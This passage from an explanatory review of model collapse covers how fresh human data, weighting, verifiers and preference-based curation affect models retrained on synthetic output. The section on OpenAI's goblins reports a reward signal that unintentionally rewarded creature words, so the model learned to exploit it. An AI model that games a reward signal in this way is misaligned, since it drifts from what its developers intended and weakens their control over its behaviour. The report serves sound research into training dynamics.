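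Even a stable loop can produce a worse estimate than its real data alone. If the real tenth in the mean example consists of the same points in every generation, the error settles at 14.7 times $\sigma^2/M$, compared with 10 for those points alone and 5.3 when the tenth is fresh. He et al. explain that all the synthetic samples derive from one batch of real data, so they cannot contain more information than that batch does.

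### Mistakes that every generator repeats

The errors so far have been random. Suppose instead that each model's output is shifted by an amount $b$ relative to its training data. With a fresh share $a$, the total shift $s$ settles where $s = (1-a)(s+b)$, which gives

$$s = \frac{1-a}{a}\,b.$$

A constant share of human data, whether fresh or old, therefore limits how large a repeated mistake can grow. When data accumulate without fresh human data, there is no such limit, because the human share keeps falling. Even with a constant share, the limit can be high. It is $b$ when half of the data are fresh, $9b$ when a tenth are, and $99b$ when 1% are.

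Fresh data has a similar effect under low-temperature sampling. At a temperature of 0.9, a bell curve loses nearly all its variance if each dataset is entirely replaced by model output, but it keeps about 53% of its original variance indefinitely if a tenth of each dataset is fresh. In the café, a sampler that drops every drink below 2% would still never produce a hot chocolate, but the tenth of orders that are real would keep the drink at about 0.1% of the data, so the model would continue to underestimate its share tenfold.

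Repeated mistakes also limit how much synthetic data a developer can usefully add. Suppose that each generation has $R$ fresh real points. Synthetic points reduce the random error but increase the shift, and the two effects cancel when

$$\frac{a^2}{(1-a)(2-a)} = \frac{R\,b^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

If the real share falls below the solution for $a$, the mixture is worse than the fresh points alone. The table assumes each model adds a shift of only 0.01 standard deviations.

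| Fresh real points per generation | Real share needed for synthetic data to help |
|---|---|
| 100 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 67% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% |

A developer with little real data can tolerate a flawed generator, because random error is the larger problem. With a million real points, random error is so small that even a slight shift in the generator's output outweighs any benefit. This may explain why, in Alemohammad and colleagues' loop with fresh data, a modest amount of synthetic data improved the models and a larger amount made them worse. The mean example has no such threshold when the errors are purely random.

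### Why the scaling law can flatten

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) extends this reasoning to very large datasets and reaches the most pessimistic result on mixed data. It studies regression on a mixture of real and synthetic examples, and concludes that a constant share of synthetic data can stop further data from improving the model. In their review, Xie and Hu summarize the result as showing that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse.

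The mechanism is easy to see with a mean. Suppose that a share $s$ of $N$ training points comes from a generator whose mean is wrong by $b$. The expected squared error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N} + s^2b^2.$$

The first term shrinks to zero as the dataset grows, but the second doesn't depend on $N$, so the scaling law eventually flattens. If the generator is off by a tenth of a standard deviation and supplies 10% of the data, the model can never be more accurate than one trained on 10,000 clean points. With 1% synthetic data, the limit is a million clean points.

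This argument assumes that the generator's error stays the same however large the dataset becomes. That seems reasonable when a developer fills ever larger datasets from one existing model. It is less reasonable when each new generator learns from more data than the last, or when someone checks the synthetic data before use.

Giving the synthetic data less weight does not solve the problem. Dohmatob and colleagues tested this by assigning one weight to all the real examples and another to all the synthetic ones. Their theory predicts that the best weight for the synthetic data is approximately zero, which amounts to discarding them. The mean example shows when this happens. With $R$ real points and an unlimited synthetic supply that is off by $b$, the best weight for the synthetic estimate is

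$$\frac{\sigma^2/R}{\sigma^2/R + b^2}.$$

For $b = 0.1\sigma$, this is 50% with 100 real points and 0.01% with a million. Discarding synthetic data is therefore sound advice for someone with plenty of real data but may be wrong for someone with very little.

*A Tale of Tails*, an earlier paper with several of the same authors, connects the scaling law to missing rare cases. To see how such a link can arise in a simplified case, suppose an item's frequency is proportional to one over the square of its rank, and a model handles an item correctly only if it occurs in the training data. After $N$ real examples, the items not yet seen have a combined probability of about $0.69/\sqrt N$. This is the model's error rate, so a hundred times more data reduces it to a tenth.

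Suppose a generator never produces anything beyond rank 1,000. Training a model only on this generator's output leaves an error of at least 0.06%, however many samples are used. Training on about 1.3 million real examples would give the same error, and more real examples would reduce it further.

In this case, unlike the previous one, a constant share of real data removes the floor. If a tenth of the data are real, the missing items eventually appear there, but the model needs about ten times as many examples in total to learn them. A generator that omits rare items therefore only delays learning them, while one that gives wrong answers to questions the real data also cover can stop progress altogether, because adding more data doesn't change the ratio of wrong answers to right ones.

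### Giving real data more weight

When errors are random, treating every point equally wastes information. He and colleagues analysed a loop with $R$ fresh real points and $S$ synthetic ones per generation, in which the real batch as a whole receives weight $w$ and the synthetic batch $1-w$. With $k = R/S$, the long-run error of the mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{R}\cdot\frac{w^2+(1-w)^2k}{2w-w^2},$$

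and the weight that minimizes it is

$$w^* = \frac{\sqrt{k^2+4k}-k}{2}.$$

If the real and synthetic batches are the same size, $w^*$ is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. In simulations with 100 real and 100 synthetic points per generation, the error was lowest at a weight of about 0.62 for both bell curves and several kinds of regression.

When the two batches are equal in size, golden-ratio weighting lowers the error by only about 7% compared with simple pooling, which gives each batch a weight of one half. Weighting matters much more when real data are scarce. At a fresh share of 10%, the best weight for the real batch is 0.28, which reduces the error from $5.3\sigma^2/M$ to $2.8\sigma^2/M$ and lowers the ceiling on a repeated shift from $9b$ to about $2.5b$.

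If real and synthetic data are weighted optimally and errors are purely random, even a tiny share of real data can keep error low. With 100 real points and a million synthetic ones in each generation, the error eventually matches that of about 10,000 real points. The extra accuracy comes from information in earlier real data that the models pass along, so it takes several hundred generations to build up. Any repeated mistake would build up over the same period.

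Estimating a variance requires more care because, as He and colleagues prove, the expected squared error of the estimate is infinite if the real batch has too little weight. For a bell curve with 900 synthetic points per generation, the threshold is a weight of about 0.11%. A few runs with enormous variances are enough to make the average infinite, as in the loop without any real data.

To apply such weights, a developer must know which points are real. He and colleagues suggest that watermarks and detection software could help. Their method is for developers who can't keep old data, for instance because privacy law limits how long they may store personal information. If a developer can keep all the real data, the error falls in proportion to $1/n$ over $n$ generations. No constant weight achieves that, but He and colleagues show that changing the weight with the planned number of generations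 comes close if there is enough synthetic data.

*Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) extends the analysis to regression models that have more parameters than examples, as large neural networks often do. For the solution with the smallest parameters among those that fit the data exactly, the best weight for real data is again the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The best weight is at least half in every setting the paper considers. The figure of 0.28 applies to a different setting, with nine synthetic points for every real one, so it does not contradict this result.

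### When nothing is thrown away

The web keeps much of its old material while people and models add more. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026) models this as a growing pool that receives both fresh real data and new synthetic data. Each generation trains on the whole pool, with no labels to show which items are real. Under the paper's assumptions, the models converge to the true distribution for any share of fresh real data above zero.

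The share determines how fast this happens. Suppose that with $n$ clean examples, the learning method's error falls as $n^{-p}$. For a simple average, $p$ is 1/2. Wang and colleagues prove that after $n$ generations of contaminated training, the distance from the truth is at most of order

$$n^{-\min(p,\,a)},$$

apart from a logarithmic factor when $p = a$. If the fresh share is larger than $p$, contamination doesn't reduce the rate. If it is smaller, the share itself sets the rate.

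A short calculation shows where the exponent comes from. Let $D$ be the pool's average error after $n-1$ equal batches, and suppose that each model copies the pool exactly. In the next batch, the real part has no error and the synthetic part has error $D$, so the batch as a whole has error $(1-a)D$. The pool's new average is

$$\frac{(n-1)D+(1-a)D}{n} = \left(1-\frac an\right)D.$$

Multiplying these factors over many generations gives a decline proportional to $n^{-a}$. At a fresh share of 10%, halving the error takes 1,024 times as many generations. With clean data and $p = 1/2$, it would take four times as many.

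The mean example shows that such a guarantee may be of little practical use. Suppose the first batch is entirely real and later batches are 10% real. The squared error, in multiples of $\sigma^2/M$, is 1.12 at generation 10, 0.78 at generation 100 and 0.50 at generation 1,000. By then, the pool contains about 101 batches' worth of real points. If the developer could identify those points and use only them, the error would be 0.01, about 50 times smaller. The models do converge to the truth, but most of the real data's value is lost because the synthetic data are unlabelled.

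Two assumptions limit the theorem. The learning method must converge at a known rate on both the real distribution and the mixtures that arise in the loop. A sampler that always favours likely outputs fails this condition because its error doesn't shrink as the data grow. The theorem also requires a convex measure of distance, such as Wasserstein distance or total variation. Wang and colleagues note that training objectives based on cross-entropy don't directly satisfy the assumptions.

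The choice of distance matters for rare cases. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If hot chocolate disappears from the café's model, total variation rises by only one percentage point, but cross-entropy becomes infinite.

Wang and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data for 2,000 generations, and the measured rates broadly matched its predictions. They also fine-tuned a GPT model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text for 50 rounds, each of which trained the previous round's model further on 1,024 blocks of 1,024 tokens. Variety fell almost to zero without real text, but with 10% real text it held up and perplexity on real text kept falling.

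This is encouraging for a 10% share of real data, but it doesn't show that the synthetic text was harmless. The 10% run received about 100 new real blocks in every round, and the researchers did not train a model on those blocks alone for comparison. Each round also used only part of the pool. The researchers reason that earlier data remain in the model's parameters, but that is a weaker form of retention than keeping the data itself.

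Fresh human data can also be biased. If the data always come from the same skewed source, the loop converges to that source's distribution instead of the true one. If developers gradually correct the skew, so that it falls as $n^{-q}$, the rate becomes $n^{-\min(p,q,a)}$, which is set by the slowest of the three processes. Wang and colleagues add that the distinction between real and synthetic data is becoming less clear, because people now write and edit with AI systems. A document that counts as human may therefore contain some of the errors it is supposed to correct.

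### Diffusion models

One analysis of diffusion models leads to nearly the same formula as the one for means and regressions, though results for those do not necessarily carry over to image generators. A diffusion model learns the "score", the direction in which the probability density increases fastest at each level of noise, and follows it to turn noise into an image. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) studies a loop in which a share $a$ of each model's training data is fresh and real and the rest is sampled from the previous model, with no labels to tell them apart.

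They measure the gap between the model and the real distribution by the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative differences in probability. If the score errors are small, this gap after $N$ generations is, up to constant factors and a bias term, of the same order as

$$\sum_{m=0}^{N-1}(1-a)^{2m}\,\varepsilon_{N-1-m}^2,$$

where $\varepsilon_i^2$ is the score error made in training round $i$. Errors fade by the same factor, $(1-a)^2$, as in the mean example. At a fresh share of 10%, an error from ten generations ago still has 12% of its original weight. At 50%, it has about a millionth.

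Khelifa and colleagues prove both a lower and an upper bound on the gap. The gap cannot go to zero if every generation adds at least some fixed amount of error, but it stays bounded if the errors shrink quickly enough for their sum to be finite. They also trained models on an artificial distribution with several clusters in ten dimensions. After 20 generations, the clusters had dispersed with 10% fresh data, had spread somewhat but kept their structure with 50%, and were stable with 90%.

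The theory applies only when the models estimate the score accurately. Khelifa and colleagues note that the number of samples this takes may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. They expect images to need fewer samples than their pixel count suggests, because real images occupy a small part of the space of possible images.

### Models that train on one another

A developer's share of human data may not be enough if the rest of its training data comes from a model that is getting worse. Wu and colleagues represent a group of models as a network, with an arrow from each model to any model that trains on its output. Natural data sources have no incoming arrows. A model that never updates is also a stable source, since its errors do not grow.

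In their analysis, a model collapses if training on its own output or that of other models brings in an unstable source, meaning one with no path back to stable data. Suppose company A trains each model only on the output of its last one, while company B uses half human data and half output from A. In the example of estimating a mean, A's error after 100 generations is 100 times $\sigma^2/M$, and a model that B then trains has an error of 26 times $\sigma^2/M$. B's error keeps growing with A's, although half of B's data are always fresh and human. If B had used its own output instead of A's, its error would have settled at 1.33 times $\sigma^2/M$.

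An indirect supply of human data can be enough to prevent this. If A takes 10% of its data from B, A's error settles at about 9.9 and B's at about 3.5, even though A never trains on human data directly. Wu and colleagues prove results of this kind for linear regression and, with very large samples, for a broad class of other statistical models. They also cite earlier work on regression suggesting that when every model learns from all the others, the models may perform better but become more alike.

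For web data, this means the risk of collapse depends on which models wrote the synthetic text and what those models trained on, as well as on the proportion of human text.

### One real example

The smallest amount of fresh data with a published guarantee is one example per generation. Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* reported in 2026 that adding one human-made data point to an AI's training data could prevent collapse, even if all the other data were synthetic. The study appeared in *Physical Review Letters* that May. The preprint, *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), makes a narrower claim about a loop that receives a new external data point at every generation and models that belong to exponential families, a class of simple distributions that includes the bell curve and the Poisson distribution.

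Without outside data, these models end up in a state from which they can't escape, such as the café in which every order is coffee. Jangjoo and colleagues show that $m$ real examples per generation can lead instead to a stable pattern of fluctuation. Over a long run, the probability of finding the model at parameters $\theta$ is proportional to

$$e^{-2m\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\theta)},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the model describes the real source $q$. The number of synthetic samples does not appear in the formula, so one real example can have this effect however many synthetic ones surround it. In ordinary statistics, its influence would vanish as the dataset grew.

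The fluctuations can be very large. In the example of estimating a mean, one real point per generation leaves a squared error of $\sigma^2/2$, the same as the average of two real measurements. If each generation has 1,000 points, that is 500 times the squared error of a clean dataset of the same size.

Suppose each model in the café example trains on 999 synthetic orders and one real one. Coffee's share then fluctuates around 62% with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. The diversity score settles at about two thirds of its true value on average, but hot chocolate is missing from about 88% of the datasets. A real customer orders one about every 100 generations, so it always comes back eventually, but it usually disappears again soon afterwards.

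Jangjoo and colleagues found that regularization, a penalty that pulls the parameters towards preferred values, can also prevent collapse in some models. With regularization and no real data, the long-run distribution of the parameters depends only on the penalty. The model avoids collapse only in the sense that its output stays varied, because it retains nothing of what it learned from people. In their Poisson example, the penalty they tried did not keep the output varied either. They acknowledge that large neural networks operate under very different conditions from their models.

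### Which results conflict?

The table lists the main results and the standard by which each one judges a model.

| Regime | Main assumption | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same human data every generation (Bertrand and colleagues) | Good first model and enough human data | Models stay near the best one in their family | The best model in the family |
| Constant synthetic share (*Strong Model Collapse*) | The generator's error doesn't shrink as data grow | More data eventually stop helping | The scaling law for real data |
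| Fresh data, no archive, chosen weights (He and colleagues) | Real data are identifiable and errors are random | Error settles below that of the latest real batch alone | The latest real batch |
| Fresh data, everything kept (Wang and colleagues) | The method can learn the mixtures in the loop | Error goes to zero, slowly if the fresh share is small | The true distribution |
| Fresh data, diffusion models (Khelifa and colleagues) | Small score errors | Old errors fade, but persistent new ones leave a gap | The true distribution |
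| Models that train on one another (Wu and colleagues) | All models have the same target | Error is controlled if all sources lead back to stable data | The same amount of natural data |
| One real example per generation (Jangjoo and colleagues) | Some exponential families | The model doesn't get stuck for good | A model stuck on a few outputs |

The most sharply opposed findings are that a single real example prevents collapse and that a small share of synthetic data causes it. They differ mostly because the researchers define collapse differently. Jangjoo and colleagues check whether the model keeps moving around the truth, while Dohmatob and colleagues check whether more data still improve it. A café model that forgets hot chocolate most of the time would not count as collapsed under the first definition, but it would fail almost any test of accuracy.

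Wang and colleagues find that the error vanishes, while Khelifa and colleagues find a permanent gap, because they consider different training conditions. Wang and colleagues have each model train on a larger pool than the last, so it makes smaller errors. The gap Khelifa and colleagues describe persists only if the new errors don't shrink.

Dohmatob and colleagues disagree with He and colleagues about something more substantial, because the two groups would give a developer opposite advice about whether to use synthetic data at all. Both are right under their own assumptions, but they differ on whether a generator's errors are random and shrink with more data, or systematic and permanent. The answer depends on the particular model, so mathematics alone can't settle it.

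The experiments with 10% fresh data also gave different results. Khelifa and colleagues' clusters dispersed within 20 generations, while Wang and colleagues' language model was still improving after 50. The two tests used different types of model, data and measures of quality, and the language model had already been trained extensively on human text. A share that protects one system may therefore be too small for another.

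## What changes when outputs are selected before they are reused?

Selection can turn a loop that degrades models into one that improves them, because the person or program that selects the outputs may have information that the model lacks. Later models move towards the outputs that the selector accepts. They may become more accurate if the selector checks for correctness, but if it rewards popularity or style, they may become more uniform or develop odd patterns. A larger dataset reduces drift but not the effect of selection, which favours the same kinds of output every time.

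Suppose the café's model sometimes invents drinks that the café doesn't sell. If an employee deletes those orders before the next model trains, the new dataset contains information about the menu that the old model didn't have. If a program instead deletes the orders that the model considers least likely, it adds no new information, and hot chocolate will probably be among the first drinks to disappear. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, describe a similar problem in statistics. When variables are selected using labels generated in the loop, the procedure can discard relevant variables that it would have kept using the original labels.

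### How good does a verifier have to be?

A verifier is a person or program that accepts or rejects outputs. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) works out how accurate a verifier must be to make synthetic data useful. *Strong Model Collapse*, by some of the same researchers, concludes that the best weight for unchecked synthetic data is about zero.

Their theory covers questions with two possible answers. A generator answers wrongly with probability $p$. The verifier keeps a correct answer with probability $\phi$ and a wrong one with probability $\psi$. Correct answers then make up a fraction $(1-p)\phi$ of everything the generator produced, and wrong answers that slip through make up $p\psi$. The correct ones are in the majority if

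$$(1-p)\,\phi > p\,\psi, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p < p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}.$$

Feng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited synthetic data, a simple classifier matches the best possible one on every question if $p$ is below the threshold $p_\star$ and learns the exact opposite of the truth if $p$ is above it. The change is abrupt because, with unlimited data, even a tiny majority determines what the classifier learns.

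If the generator is wrong 60% of the time, 1,000 answers include 400 correct ones. A verifier that keeps 90% of the correct answers and 45% of the wrong ones leaves 360 correct and 270 wrong. Its $p_\star$ is 67%, above the generator's 60% error rate, so training succeeds even though the verifier keeps almost half of the wrong answers. If it kept 70% of the wrong answers, 420 would remain, and training would fail.

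Only the ratio of $\psi$ to $\phi$ matters for the threshold. A verifier that keeps 9% of the correct answers and 4.5% of the wrong ones gives the same threshold as the one in the example, but the developer has to generate ten times as many answers. With no verification, $p_\star$ is 50%, and with a perfect verifier it is 100%.

With limited data, the results were less clear-cut. In simulations with a fairly weak verifier, a model trained on about 10,000 selected examples did better than one trained on more. One would expect this if the verifier makes consistent mistakes, because extra data don't average them out.

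### Matrices and news summaries

Feng and colleagues tested the theory on a mathematical task whose answers a computer can check exactly. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to take a small matrix and predict its eigenvalues, which are numbers that summarize what the matrix does. After training on 200,000 examples, it got within 1% of the correct values for 20.2% of new matrices.

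The model often generated a correct answer without ranking it first. When beam search returned 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was correct 60.4% of the time, but the candidate to which the model gave the highest probability was correct only 19.2% of the time. An outside check could therefore select more correct answers than the model's own scores did.

The researchers then trained new transformers on the first model's answers. With 10 million unchecked examples, 50 times as many as the first model had seen, the new model did worse than the first. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. They also tried verifiers that kept every correct answer and a fixed share of the wrong ones. The new model overtook the first at a $p_\star$ of about 0.65, when the verifier let through slightly more than half of the wrong answers.

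Feng and colleagues describe 0.65 as close to the first model's error rate, as their theory predicts, but an accuracy of 20.2% implies an error rate of about 80%. At that error rate, only about a third of the accepted answers were correct at the turning point. Training may not need a correct majority here, because wrong eigenvalues can differ from one another in many ways, whereas a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. The formula is probably better for ranking verifiers on such tasks than for predicting exactly when training will succeed.

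The second test used news summaries, which don't have a single correct answer. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with professional summaries, then had it summarize all the articles. They scored summaries by how many words they shared with the human ones and compared three ways to choose which synthetic summaries to reuse:

- Selecting the summaries most similar to the human ones worked best. Training on the top eighth even beat training on all the human summaries.
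- Selecting the summaries that the generator itself found most predictable also produced a model better than the generator.
- Selecting with Llama-3, a newer model that wrote better summaries, did about as well as choosing at random.

The selector in the first method needed a human summary of every article, so the method's success doesn't mean that synthetic summaries can replace human ones. The generator's success in choosing its own training data also depended on outside information, because the articles it chose among were all written by people and it hadn't seen them in training. Feng and colleagues suggest that the generator favoured examples that were easy to learn. They also suggest that Llama-3's judgments correlated less well with the quality of Llama-2's text, so a model that writes better isn't necessarily a better verifier.

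### What happens when the check is repeated?

Those experiments covered one round of selection. Over many rounds, a verifier's errors can determine the result. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied linear regression with a verifier that accepts a synthetic example if it is close enough to the verifier's prediction. They prove that the models first improve but eventually converge to the verifier's estimate. Making the verifier stricter changes the speed of convergence but not the final estimate.

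The mean of a bell curve shows how this can happen. Suppose the true mean is 0, the standard deviation is known to be 1, and the first model's estimate is −0.3. The verifier believes that the mean is 0.1 and accepts every value within 1 of that. Because the model's values centre on −0.3, the verifier rejects more of the low ones than the high ones, and the accepted values have a higher mean. If each model has unlimited data and estimates only the mean, the estimates are:

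| Generation | Estimated mean | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | −0.016 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| 4 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Limit | 0.100 | 0.100 |

One round of selection removes almost all of the error, but further rounds give the model most of the verifier's error. The final model is still three times as accurate as the first. If the first estimate had been 0.02, every round would have made it worse. A verifier is therefore most useful when the model is much less accurate than the verifier, and a developer may do better to stop early.

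Yi and colleagues also trained a variational autoencoder on only 500 handwritten digits and retrained it on its own output for 40 rounds. Without a verifier, the digits degraded badly and lost variety, but with one they became sharper and looked comparable to those from a model trained on all 60,000 real images.

### Verified answers in instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a language model on questions or requests paired with good answers. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated this process with five open models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, the current model wrote new questions, and OpenAI's gpt-5-mini checked and standardized the answers. The researchers added 500 of these examples to the existing data, which included all the human examples, and fine-tuned the original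 model again.

The KITE paper compares several ways of producing questions. In Self-Instruct, an older method, a model writes new tasks after seeing a few examples. KITE first estimates which skills the model lacks, then asks it for questions on those skills, using a sampler that chooses unlikely words more often. It then samples ten answers to each question and selects the questions on which the plausible answers disagree moderately, since these are neither trivial nor impossibly hard for the model.

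The table shows average accuracy on four tests of mathematics and science after five rounds.

| Model | Before tuning (%) | Human data only (%) | Self-Instruct (%) | KITE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 71.10 | 71.92 | 71.45 | 72.86 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 59.54 | 60.70 | 60.04 | 61.52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.32 | 47.48 | 46.70 | 48.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.45 | 44.55 | 43.90 | 45.23 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.22 | 58.45 | 57.56 | 59.19 |

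Although Self-Instruct had verified answers, it did worse than the human data alone for every model. KITE outperformed the human data by 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points. The choice of questions therefore mattered as well as the correctness of the answers. When Luo and colleagues removed the step that targets weak skills, Llama-3-8B's average fell to 43.2%, slightly below its score before any tuning.

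One possible reason is that a model that chooses its own questions mostly practises what it can already do. In an analysis of individual skills, Llama-3-8B trained on accumulated synthetic data got better at some kinds of school mathematics problem that it already handled well, such as those about money, but worse at some of its weaker subjects, including algebra and scheduling. This evidence is tentative, because a language model assigned the skill labels and no experts checked them.

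The gains from KITE are small. One of the tests has 500 problems, so a gain of one percentage point means five more correct answers. Luo and colleagues consider the improvement most reliable on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and don't claim a significant improvement on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. In a longer run with Llama-3.2-3B, scores rose on all four tests over nine generations, but by less each time.

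The smaller models could learn from the answers of the verifier, gpt-5-mini, which is a stronger model, so the loop was not closed. Luo and colleagues reply that every synthetic method used the same verifier, yet several fell short of the human data. The verifier's answers therefore don't explain KITE's advantage over the other methods, but KITE may still depend on them. Testing this would require the models to supply and check their own answers.

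### What happens when people choose their favourites?

Much synthetic data reaches the web because somebody liked it. For example, the image generator Midjourney gives users four pictures per request, and the public dataset JourneyDB contains pictures that users chose to enlarge. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues analysed what happens when later models train on data selected this way.

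In their model, each output $x$ has a reward, $r(x)$, which represents how much people like it. A user sees $K$ outputs and chooses each with a probability proportional to $w(x) = e^{r(x)}$. An output with $w = 2$ therefore beats one with $w = 1$ two times out of three. If $K$ is very large and the next model copies the chosen outputs perfectly, then

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{w(x)}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[w]}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\,w(x)^t.$$

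Each round multiplies an output's probability by its weight and rescales the total to 1. Outputs with above-average weights gain, and the others lose.

Suppose that customers at the café like hot chocolate best, with a weight of 2, followed by tea with 1.5 and coffee with 1. The model starts with the usual proportions. After one round, the unscaled shares are 0.62 × 1 for coffee, 0.37 × 1.5 for tea and 0.01 × 2 for hot chocolate. Dividing each by their total, 1.195, gives the second row of the table.

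| Rounds of selection | Coffee | Tea | Hot chocolate | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.0% | 37.0% | 1.0% | 1.20 |
| 1 | 51.9% | 46.4% | 1.7% | 1.25 |
| 5 | 16.5% | 74.9% | 8.5% | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.9% | 66.3% | 31.8% | 1.65 |
| 20 | 0.005% | 10.5% | 89.5% | 1.95 |
| 30 | Almost none | 0.7% | 99.3% | 2.00 |

Hot chocolate, which starts in the tail, takes over, and coffee, the most common drink at the start, disappears. Tea gains at first because it is better liked than coffee, and after five rounds it might have seemed likely to win, but it then loses to hot chocolate.

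Customers get more of what they like in every round. The new average weight is $\mathbb{E}[w^2]/\mathbb{E}[w]$, which equals the old average plus $\mathrm{Var}[w]/\mathbb{E}[w]$, so the average keeps rising until all the remaining outputs are equally popular. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model converges to the outputs with the highest reward. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, they all survive in their original proportions, so the loss of diversity depends on how finely people distinguish between outputs.

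The process is slower when users choose from only a few outputs. If they chose between two at a time, hot chocolate's share would grow by 26% in the first round instead of 67%. The calculation also leaves out sampling noise. In a small dataset, hot chocolate could disappear by chance before its popularity had much effect, and tea would take over.

Ferbach and colleagues point out that this loop resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots. RLHF raises the expected reward but penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. With very large $K$, $t$ rounds of selection have the same effect as RLHF with a penalty of strength $1/t$, so the penalty weakens with each round.

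Adding real data in every round keeps hot chocolate from taking over completely. If half of each dataset consists of real orders, the café settles at about 52% coffee, 46% tea and 2.5% hot chocolate. With 10% real orders, hot chocolate still dominates at 73%, with coffee at 12% and tea at 15%. Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on how far the models can move from the real distribution, but with four choices per request, it applies only if more than three quarters of the data are real.

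They also tested the effect on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes. When selection favoured images that a classifier labelled as aeroplanes, the generator produced almost nothing else within ten rounds. When selection favoured any image that the classifier was confident about, the classes also became increasingly unequal in size, even though the reward wasn't based on class, apparently because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When two thirds of the training data was real, the classes stayed roughly equal while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

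All this assumes that people's tastes stay the same. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the analysis to users whose preferences change along with the model, and identifies shifting preferences and a loss of diversity as the main risks. Users' choices are then no longer an independent source of information, because earlier models have helped shape them.

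### OpenAI's goblins

A well-documented case comes from OpenAI's commercial models, which began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI explained why in *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026). After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation. OpenAI looked into its verbal habits and found that ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often than before the launch and "gremlin" 52% more often, though this did not seem especially alarming at the time.

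The habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation traced much of it to "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, which had instructions to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT's output.

OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train this personality. A reward signal scored the model's responses, and training made high-scoring responses more likely. To check whether the signal favoured mentions of creatures, the company compared responses to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". Responses with either word tended to score higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined, which nobody had intended.

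The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion during training with and without them. OpenAI then searched GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data, the example responses a model learns to imitate, and found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also turned out to be verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

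OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of them.

OpenAI describes the cause as a feedback loop. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded responses contain creatures. The model then produces more responses with creatures, some of them enter the fine-tuning data, and the next round of training strengthens this tendency.

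OpenAI measured how often the words appeared, which responses the reward favoured, and how mentions rose with and without the Nerdy instructions. It also found the words in the fine-tuning data. But the claim that reusing these responses strengthened the habit is an inference, because the company reports no comparison between a model fine-tuned on the creature examples and an otherwise identical model trained without them. GPT-5.5 began training before the company had identified the faulty reward, so the reward, the reused responses or both could have caused the increase in that model.

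An independent experiment suggests that reuse alone seldom strengthens a trait. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave language models traits such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, then repeatedly trained models on the previous model's output, starting again from the original model each time. They counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth round or later, it scored at least 15 points out of 100 higher than in the first model with the trait. When the models trained on free-form documents, this happened in only 12 of 270 trials. In the others, the traits mostly persisted or faded. Amplification generally came with a loss of coherence, and one model ended up answering mostly in emojis.

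The result changed when Roe and colleagues trained models to favour one response over another. The favoured responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, which didn't have the trait. The traits reliably grew stronger when each round of training continued from the last, but mostly did not when each round started afresh.

This makes it more plausible that the reward caused most of the growth in goblins, while fine-tuning helped carry the habit into later models. The comparison is only suggestive, because Roe and colleagues used much smaller datasets, and OpenAI has not published enough detail to reproduce its training.

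### Can developers filter out synthetic text?

Developers can also select data by origin, keeping human text and discarding synthetic text. Unlike a verifier, this filter doesn't check quality, so it would discard a model's correct solution to a matrix problem and keep a person's incorrect one. It is meant to stop models from inheriting errors that nobody has checked for.

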